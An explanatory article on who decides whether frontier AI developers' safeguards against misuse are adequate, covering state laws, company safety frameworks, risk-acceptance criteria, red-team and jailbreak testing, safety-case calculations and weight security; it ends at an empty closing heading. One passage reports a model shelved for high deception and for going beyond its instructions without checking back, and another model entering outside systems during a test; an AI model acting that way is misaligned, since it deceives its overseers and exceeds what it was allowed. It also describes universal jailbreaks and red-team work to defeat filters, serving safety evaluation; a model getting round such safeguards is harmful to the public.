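# Who decides whether a frontier AI model's safeguards are good enough

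## Three questions about a dangerous capability, and the one the law leaves open

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and add protections when they find one. As of December 2026, the developer mostly decides for itself in the United States whether those protections are good enough. State laws require it to describe how it makes that judgement but set no outside standard for it. In the European Union the developer also judges first, but a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, has the power to disagree.

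### Frontier models, frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

The term "frontier model" usually means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it more precisely as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. The bill's heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a frontier developer whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since some smaller models may have harmful abilities and some large ones may have none. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, recommends using computing power as a first filter at most.

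A safety framework is a developer's document setting out how it will look for catastrophic risks in its models and what it will do about them. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025. In California law, "catastrophic" means the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including expert-level help with a biological weapon.

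Developers have already had to deal with that example. Making a biological weapon takes skills that few people have, and a model that could guide a beginner through the work would remove part of that obstacle. A framework therefore sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must provide stronger protections. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sets one threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) at systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential and to use them.

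Anthropic first acted on a version of this threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections as a precaution. The model's test results had improved enough that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that it could help a novice in this way, though the company had not shown that it could. By 2026 Anthropic was treating a later model, Claude Opus 5, as able to help with known weapons but not novel ones.

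Those protections are called safeguards (laws often say "mitigations"). In Anthropic's 2025 plan, programs called classifiers screen conversations and block dangerous exchanges as they happen. More powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions. The company worries most about "universal" jailbreaks, which unlock detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. Some trusted users get access without the blocking. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filters.

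### Crossing, adherence and adequacy

An outsider who wants to know whether the public is safe from such a model has three questions to ask. Has the model crossed the threshold? Did the developer put in place the safeguards it promised (adherence)? Are those safeguards enough (adequacy)?

The three questions call for different evidence. To judge crossing, testers assess the model through exams, expert judgement and trials in which novices attempt tasks with its help. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists what a reviewer might examine to establish a company's adherence: organisation charts, internal reports, interviews with staff, monitoring systems and code. The paper distinguishes these compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are adequate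 for the risk.

Anthropic's own record shows that the difference matters in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes what the company disclosed that August. From May 2025 until April 2026, its blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find suspicious traffic later without going back to the raw transcripts.

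Anthropic then had another of its models read every message people had sent in the period. That model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from tests in which people deliberately attack a model. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The filters may have worked well wherever they ran, but they did not run on these platforms, and testing the filters themselves would not have revealed that. The lapse also undermined Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which had not considered the contractor platforms. The company has since raised its own rating of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low".

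The reverse can also happen, and it is harder to see from outside. A developer may run every filter it promised on every conversation and still leave too much danger because it promised too little. A perfect score for adherence would then be accurate but give little assurance that the remaining danger is acceptable.

Current American law mainly covers adherence. California requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. It requires less on adequacy. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, but the clause sets no maximum level of risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois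 laws as substantially harmonised. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the main addition in Illinois is a yearly independent audit of compliance, starting in 2028.

### What a judgement of "enough" is made of

Adequacy is harder to pin down because it combines a factual estimate with a choice about values. The estimate is of residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are working. Engineers distinguish it from inherent risk, the risk before anyone adds protections, and describe both by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The choice is the acceptance criterion, the stated level or test for judging whether the residual risk is tolerable. Judging adequacy means comparing the estimate with the criterion, so even a perfect estimate is not enough by itself.

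Older industries have written criteria of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. For risks between two such limits, safety engineers commonly ask whether the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

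Frontier AI has no equivalent. Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, and Ziosi and colleagues object that these use what a model can do as a proxy for risk, without directly stating how likely or how severe the harm would be. A capability threshold can help a developer decide when a model needs safeguards, but not whether those safeguards are adequate. Frameworks do contain a further test for that. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* separates "enabling capability" thresholds, which trigger safeguards, from "residual risk" thresholds, which determine whether a model with those safeguards may go ahead. Most companies' documents define residual risk thresholds only in qualitative terms, for example that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

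There are good reasons for the vagueness. Aviation regulators can draw on long records of failures whose causes engineers understand. For AI-assisted catastrophes, the Frontier Model Forum points to the lack of historical data, the possibility of unprecedented failures, and the difficulty of modelling how people and systems will interact. A precise limit on risk is not much use to someone who cannot estimate that risk. Still, any developer that releases such a model has accepted some level of residual risk, whether or not it has written that level down.

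### An invented example

The figures below are made up, and they stand for no real model or company. Suppose that people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a model to build a biological weapon. The safeguards stop 98% of them, which leaves 20. Of those 20, suppose that 1 in 200 goes on to cause the harm. The residual risk is then

1,000 × 0.02 × 1/200 = 0.1 expected events a year,

or one event every ten years on average. Had there been no safeguards, and had the same 1 in 200 applied to all the attempts, the figure would have been 5 a year.

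Once everyone agrees on the evidence, whoever sets the acceptance criterion decides whether the model is released. Suppose two developers have run the same tests and agree on this evidence, including that their safeguards have cut the risk by 98%. One has the criterion "cut the risk by 90%", so it passes and releases its model. The other has the criterion "under 0.01 expected events a year", which it fails by a factor of ten, so its model stays in the laboratory. To pass, it would need safeguards that stop more than 99.8% of attempts.

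The criteria also give different results when the number of attempts changes. If the model becomes popular and attempts rise to 10,000 a year, the expected number of events rises to one a year. The developer with the percentage criterion still passes because the percentage is still 98%, while the developer with the fixed limit is now at a hundred times that limit.

Another common kind of criterion compares a model with what already exists. Suppose a rival sells an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 95% of the same 1,000 attempts, leaving 0.25 expected events a year. A developer at 0.1 easily keeps a promise to be no more dangerous than its competitors. Specialists call the added danger, measured against a baseline, marginal risk. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using several baselines, including human performance, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.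 The weakness of this approach is that risks add up across developers. Ten developers at 0.1, each facing its own 1,000 attempts, would together produce one expected event a year, even though none did worse than the rest. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", but also gives the counterargument that a fixed limit could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on.

The example treats the estimate as known, but in reality all three inputs would be uncertain. If the safeguards really stopped only 95% of attempts, and the tests had overstated their effect, the residual risk would be 0.25 a year, not 0.1. If instead only 1 in 2,000 of the remaining attempts caused the harm, the risk would be 0.01, which is the stricter developer's limit. So a company that dislikes a verdict can also change it by revising an input, and outsiders will struggle to object unless they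 can see how the company arrived at the figure. One remedy is a safety margin, a gap left between the estimate and the limit to allow for error. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies' thresholds often lack one.

The sum also leaves out severity. An "event" could be an attack that injures 51 people, the minimum under California's definition, or the start of a pandemic. A limit of 0.01 a year might be reasonable for such an attack but far too high for a pandemic.

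### Who might set the criterion

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in safety-critical engineering, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the residual risk or put more resources into reducing it. The risk owner need not be the party that set the limit on acceptable risk. In American aviation, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and manufacturers have to meet it. An AI developer that certifies its own safeguards both sets the criterion and declares that it has met it.

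The companies do not defend this arrangement as permanent. The Frontier Model Forum holds that developers can be open about their thresholds, but that deciding what risks are acceptable for what benefits requires public debate and appropriate governance. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its safety recommendations across the industry is probably for third parties to judge which developers' safety arguments are adequate. Companies give up little by saying this while no third party has taken on the work, but they do concede the main point, that the choice is not purely technical.

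The possible judges, roughly in the order people propose them, are the developer, a court, the developer's employees, a regulator, technical standards bodies, auditors, a government that examines models before release, and outside evaluators.

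## Developers judge their own safeguards, from 2023

Developers were the first to judge their own safeguards, largely because nobody else was doing so. METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level; Anthropic itself would judge what was adequate.

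Governments encouraged the approach. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a UK government paper for the first international AI summit in November 2023, recommended that companies set thresholds and matching mitigations in advance and be ready to pause if the mitigations were not in place. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. OpenAI (2025), in a progress report before the following summit, counted its December 2023 framework towards those pledges.

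### Who signs

Anthropic now bases the decision on a document called a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, with a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between. Under the policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues check the draft for weak reasoning and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment on it. The draft then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or deploy can go ahead.

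They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the company's directors. Normally neither has to approve, but both must when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds to that from other companies' models. A board can always dismiss a chief executive, but that is a much less targeted way to object than voting on a report.

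Outsiders have a smaller role. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that could automate AI research on a large scale and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk themselves. The Trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers may publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy, and this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

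Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff describe the protections and the evidence for them in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees, reviews the report and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Anthropic's procedure does not ordinarily give its directors that explicit power, and neither company gives outsiders a vote.

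Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the third version of a document that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, first issued in May 2024. Under the second version, from February 2025, Google could make a model generally available only after a "corporate governance body" had found its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The April 2026 revision added a section on governance. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes other parts of the update but calls that section thin, and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate", which gives the company wide discretion over when to do so.

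OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their voluntary frameworks separate from the documents they write to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as its framework under California law and may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework. So an outsider who wants to hold a company to a commitment must first check which document it comes from.

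### The words for "enough"

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the "High" capability level must meet this standard before release, and a model at the "Critical" level must also meet it during development. OpenAI announced the current version of its framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally leave out the level of assurance, meaning how sure the company must be that the protections work.

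Anthropic uses several tests, some more binding than others. The most demanding requires a developer to make "a strong argument" that its model will not make users significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends this test to the whole industry but declines to follow it unconditionally on its own. For help with known biological and chemical weapons, it expects to meet the test but does not guarantee it. It does promise to maintain its existing protections against such help, including filters at least as strong as its first ones.

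| Framework | Words for "enough" | Status | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Condition for release, and for development at the Critical level | Whether the company held its review and reached this finding |
| Anthropic, for the industry | "A strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely | Recommendation | Whether the published argument persuades |
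| Anthropic, for known weapons | Filters "at least as robust as" its initial ones | Company plan | Whether old attacks do worse against the new filters, given access to both |
| Anthropic, in each Risk Report | Benefits justify the remaining risks | Duty to explain its view | Whether the explanation is there and holds up |
| Google DeepMind | Plans "to ensure severe risks are mitigated" | General aim | Whether a plan exists |

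The easiest of these standards to check is that Anthropic's new filters be as strong as its old ones, since a tester with the right access could run the same attacks against both and compare the results. It is also one of the least ambitious, because equally strong filters may no longer be enough once the model behind them has become more dangerous. The standard of "a strong argument" rises with the danger, since a more capable model needs a better argument, but competent readers may disagree about whether an argument is strong, and the policy has no way to settle the disagreement.

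OpenAI's phrase is even looser. The two developers in the invented example reached opposite decisions on identical evidence, but both could truthfully say they had asked whether their safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk.

Security is somewhat easier to assess. Google's April 2026 revision raised its standard for protecting models against misuse to a level that builds on a published scale from the research organisation RAND, and added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. An expert could compare Google's controls with that scale. These frameworks include no similar scale for the filters meant to stop a model from helping with a weapon.

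### When a rival releases with weaker safeguards

OpenAI's framework says the company may "adjust" its own safeguard requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with poor protections, according to the press report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the release has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

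Using the earlier figures, suppose a rival's safeguards stop 95% of 1,000 attempts a year, while the careful developer's stop 98%. The careful developer could relax its safeguards to 96% and still be more protective than the rival, but its residual risk would double, from 0.1 expected events a year to 0.2. It could argue that anyone it had been blocking could have used the rival's model, so the world is hardly worse off. That argument holds if attackers switch easily, but not if many of them give up after being refused or if the careful developer's model is better for the task.

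Anthropic's first policy promised to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

Anthropic replaced the promise with commitments that depend on its competitors, and the strictest of them cover models capable enough to automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its protections match theirs. If a rival is near and has weak safeguards,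 which seems the most likely case in a close race, the policy requires no delay, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider one.

If the company believes that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk and relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its rivals compare, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. These obligations are useful, but they don't limit the risk. Anthropic worried that reckless developers would set the pace for everyone, and under clauses like these they can also lower the standard of protection.

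### Decisions against going ahead

In 2026, companies did not always pass themselves, which makes self-certification harder to dismiss. The clearest series of decisions began with Astra, an OpenAI model that was still unreleased that summer. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Around the same time, another unreleased model got into outside systems during a cybersecurity test, in an episode involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

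OpenAI then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the pause would last while the company strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of its framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the overhead of the added monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

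On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI set out stronger safeguards, judged for itself that they were enough, and put GPT-6 Astra on sale that month.

OpenAI had planned to release the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal had broken the story, that it would not. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking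 back, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

This was a real refusal, close to the launch date, and it presumably cost money. It concerned the model's own conduct more than its usefulness to terrorists or hackers, so it is weaker evidence about misuse filters. An outsider cannot tell from the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" how high the bar was or how far short the model fell. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

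On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. In pausing release, Anthropic judged its own filters not good enough for its next models, and it will also judge when they have improved enough.

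Refusals like these show that a model can fail a company's internal standard and that the company will sometimes make sacrifices to uphold it. They are much weaker evidence about the models that passed. A developer could sincerely reject the worst of ten models and release nine that may all carry more risk than the public would accept. To find out, someone outside the company would have to examine the approvals, using the company's evidence and a criterion the company did not choose. A public record of refusals is also a poor sample, because outsiders cannot count the times a safety team objected and was overruled.

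### Should the developer be the judge?

The best argument for self-certification is that the developer knows the most about the model. Its staff trained it, can test it before anyone else, and can see how people use it. Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI published its August warning about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion, which was based on results from the previous few days. In 2024, Anthropic stopped having its board approve tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often. Outside review is still immature, and Anthropic calls its own use of it an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the work.

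Access is partly a matter of choice, though, since a company can give it to outsiders, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do. Knowing a model well helps a company estimate the residual risk, but gives it no special standing to decide how much of that risk other people should bear. Speed is a stronger argument, especially in an emergency, when a developer may need to restrict a model within hours. But this is a better reason to let a company restrict a model quickly than to let it approve its own safeguards alone.

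The main objection is that developers have a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signs its Risk Reports and also answers for its revenue, and the company can lose customers to a competitor if it delays a release. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the writer Dave Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was ahead in the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Karpf's case against letting the industry police itself does not depend on anyone being insincere. Amodei concedes part of it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

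Amodei replies that they can also spur a "race to the top". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. This kind of competition could plausibly spread practices that recruits or customers can see, such as publishing a risk report. But it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether a filter leaves too much risk, so getting that right is probably among the things such competition rewards least.

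The other objection is that developers change the criteria, sometimes just as they start to matter. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under its stronger protections, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework in August 2026, as Astra approached the highest threshold in the existing version. In 2025 it had stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could talk people into almost anything, saying that this did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz found this reasoning unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

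The companies can fairly answer that a framework from 2023 would be a bad guide to a model from 2026. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls were too rigid, and argued that the insiders it had excluded were not the main danger at that level of capability. It publishes a log of its changes, some of which tightened the policy. In April 2026, for example, it gave the Trust the power to call for outside reviews and approve the reviewer. OpenAI's rewrite may also turn out stricter than the text it replaces. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

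The problem is who revises the policy, not the revision itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and also decide whether the company's models meet its requirements. The board approves the changes after consulting the Trust.

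## How safeguards are tested, 2024 to 2026

Developers still produce most of the evidence that people inside and outside the company use to judge its safeguards. In February 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a procedure for gathering this evidence. It drew on AISI's own tests of models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under the procedure, the developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists them, collects evidence of how well they work and plans to test them again after release. The developer itself then decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, though AISI recommends showing the reasoning to outsiders.

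### The threat and the layers of defence

A requirement such as "prevent misuse" is too vague to test, so AISI advises developers to say which attackers they have in mind. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers from AISI and the nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical developer worried about novices. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it takes more than two weeks. Safeguards that stop novices may fail against a well-funded group with trained scientists, so a test result means little without a description of the attacker.

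The imaginary developer trains its model to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers on requests and answers, checks users' identities and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it retrains the model and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found.

Real products can redirect a request instead of refusing it. When the classifiers in Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, detect a cybersecurity request, an older and weaker Claude model answers it. Anthropic found that, as a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as the older model on cybersecurity tests. Nobody has established which mix of layers is best. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) does not recommend one, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new kinds of attack.

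### Refusals, false alarms and expert hours

The simplest measure is the share of harmful requests a model refuses. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a 2026 test of 52 models on 542 questions, all written by specialists with doctorates. SecureBio holds that models should refuse to answer 249 of the questions for anyone, and another 149 for anyone except verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some are close to what a model should refuse.

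The least cautious model refused under 10% of the dangerous questions, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. Nearly every model answered nearly every harmless question, and the lowest rate was 75%. Most of the mistaken refusals were on questions close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous, which suggests that developers could reduce them by defining that boundary more precisely.

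The benchmark does not yet cover jailbreaks, so its refusal rates describe people who ask openly. A determined attacker will do more than that.

False alarm rates can also differ in real use, where harmless questions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's filters, therefore measures how often the filters refuse ordinary traffic in the first week after they go live. To reduce false alarms, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards in August 2026 so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The change gave up very little safety if almost all the requests it unblocked were harmless. To find out, anyone judging the safeguards would need to know how many dangerous requests the old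 and new settings each let through.

Testers hire a red team, a group that plays the attacker, and record how long it takes to get round the safeguards. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reported that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Finding one was getting harder, at least in some areas. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best defended areas, and AISI found much less progress elsewhere.

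Hours are easier to interpret than a bare "pass", but they can also reflect a team's skill or luck. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also counts the serious weaknesses found per thousand red-team queries, to account for some systems being attacked more than others. AISI cautions that a model's willingness to answer may not indicate risk, because the measure does not cover whether the answer was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

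A long search that finds nothing is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Before Fable 5 came out, a public contest to break its cybersecurity safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* reported that contestants found two jailbreaks that worked only on particular, simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak. If every hour of searching had the same chance of success, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours would still be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with an average of one every 330 hours or so. Once a model is on sale, the public can very quickly put in 330 hours of searching.

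### Testing the layers together, and again after release

Testing each layer separately helps a developer find the weak one, but those results alone don't show how much protection the layers provide together. Suppose two filters each catch 90% of harmful requests. Only 1% of harmful requests get past both if the filters' misses are independent, but 10% do if both miss the same requests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a combined test can also reveal weaknesses in how parts interact, even when each part works properly alone.

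Red teams are small and have limited time, so developers often give them extra help. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests telling the team exactly how the defences work, or loosening the defences during the test. It also recommends keeping the attackers separate from the people who built the safeguards, because the builders may miss the same weaknesses in testing that they missed in design. Clymer and colleagues add that red-team contractors should get a bonus for defeating the safeguards and should own no shares in the developer, since shareholders gain when the model passes.

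Test results soon go out of date because models change. During the three months when SecureBio was finishing its benchmark, refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20, and hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks also improve. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which makes older figures for the human effort needed to jailbreak a model harder to rely on.

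Developers can often repair a weakness once they know about it. Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July 2026, after a jailbreak had led the US government to restrict it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known attack and is little evidence of how well the safeguards would block a new one. Developers cannot make such repairs to open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they no longer control the copies.

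A single model can also come with several sets of safeguards. Anthropic sells one model to the general public as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong biology and cybersecurity protections, and to organisations it has vetted as Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). GovAI's June 2026 report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report separately on the adequacy of safeguards for each major way they offer a model. If Anthropic had done that for its contractor platforms, it might have noticed sooner that their filters were off.

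### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

A pile of such results does not amount to a verdict. A safety case connects them in an argument whose main claim rests on smaller claims, each with its own evidence. In Clymer and colleagues' example the main claim is that the model, with its safeguards, does not add more than a set amount of expected harm, which they call T. They get there through an "uplift model", a calculation that turns the red team's hours into a yearly risk:

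risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage a successful attempt would do. The function *f(t)* describes how long attackers are prepared to keep trying, and *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers.

The developer works out this risk without its model, using experts' estimates, and then with the model but no safeguards, using tests of what the model can do. Next, each member of the red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and a grader scores every answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be with no restrictions). This gives a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer adds time to the testers' hours instead of banning their accounts, since bans would interrupt the search. The amount added depends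 on how long a second team needs to get round the identity checks.

The curves then stretch the attacker's timetable. If novices make *Q* harmful requests a day, *r* requests take them *r/Q* days on an unprotected model. Safeguards add *E(r)*, the time needed to get those requests through, so that

p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q).

Attackers reach the same chance of success as before, but later, and the safeguards work because some of them give up in the meantime. Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without its model to get the risk the model adds.

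In the invented example from earlier in this reference, 1,000 attempts a year were expected to lead to 5 events without safeguards and 0.1 with them. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and makes five a day, so an attempt on the unprotected model takes 20 days. The red team finds that getting 100 requests past the safeguards takes another 40 days. All 1,000 people would have spent 20 days, but only 20 of them will spend 60. Each of those 20 has a 1 in 200 chance of success, which gives 0.1 expected events a year.

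The 40 days were measured in a test, but the figure of 20 stubborn people is based on experts' opinion about how patient would-be terrorists are. If 100 people would persist for 60 days, the risk would be 0.5 a year, five times as high, even though the red team's result would be the same.

The calculation also helps a developer plan for sudden failure. Clymer and colleagues simulated a release in which a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working altogether. Risk rose quickly, but with the example settings it took three months to pass T. The developer in their example promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it would act in time, although Clymer and colleagues say that the one-month deadline is arbitrary. The method gives much less assurance about harms that take only a few days or a handful of requests, which they leave for later work.

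They call their model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters and accept that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. One assumption is that an AI model helps attackers only by saving them time. Several of the smaller claims rest only on "expert assessment", including the claim that the test requests resemble those real attackers would make.

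The approach is still useful because it shows an outsider which number to challenge. Companies had not done this much when the website AI Lab Watch examined their biology safeguards. Its *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, but not a full safety case.

### Protecting the weights

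Red-team results offer no assurance if someone steals the model's weights and removes the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues' safety case addresses this with one line of evidence, that nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That claim is reasonable for a novice with $30,000, but less so for an intelligence agency or a criminal group that might put the stolen model online for novices to use.

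Security specialists grade protection by the attacker it should withstand. The RAND scale that Google uses has five levels. Level one should stop amateurs, and level two should stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level three is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, level four the routine hacking operations of the most capable states, and level five the operations those states care about most.

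At the lower security levels, an assessor can hire people to try to break in and see whether they succeed. Nobody can realistically rehearse a state's top-priority operation, which might last for years and involve recruiting the developer's staff. For that threat, the assessor has to check which controls exist and rely on experts to judge what they would stop. AI Lab Watch considers protecting weights from states far harder than protecting them from hacker groups. A developer also can't recall stolen weights, though it can patch a faulty filter.

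### Safeguards against the model's own conduct

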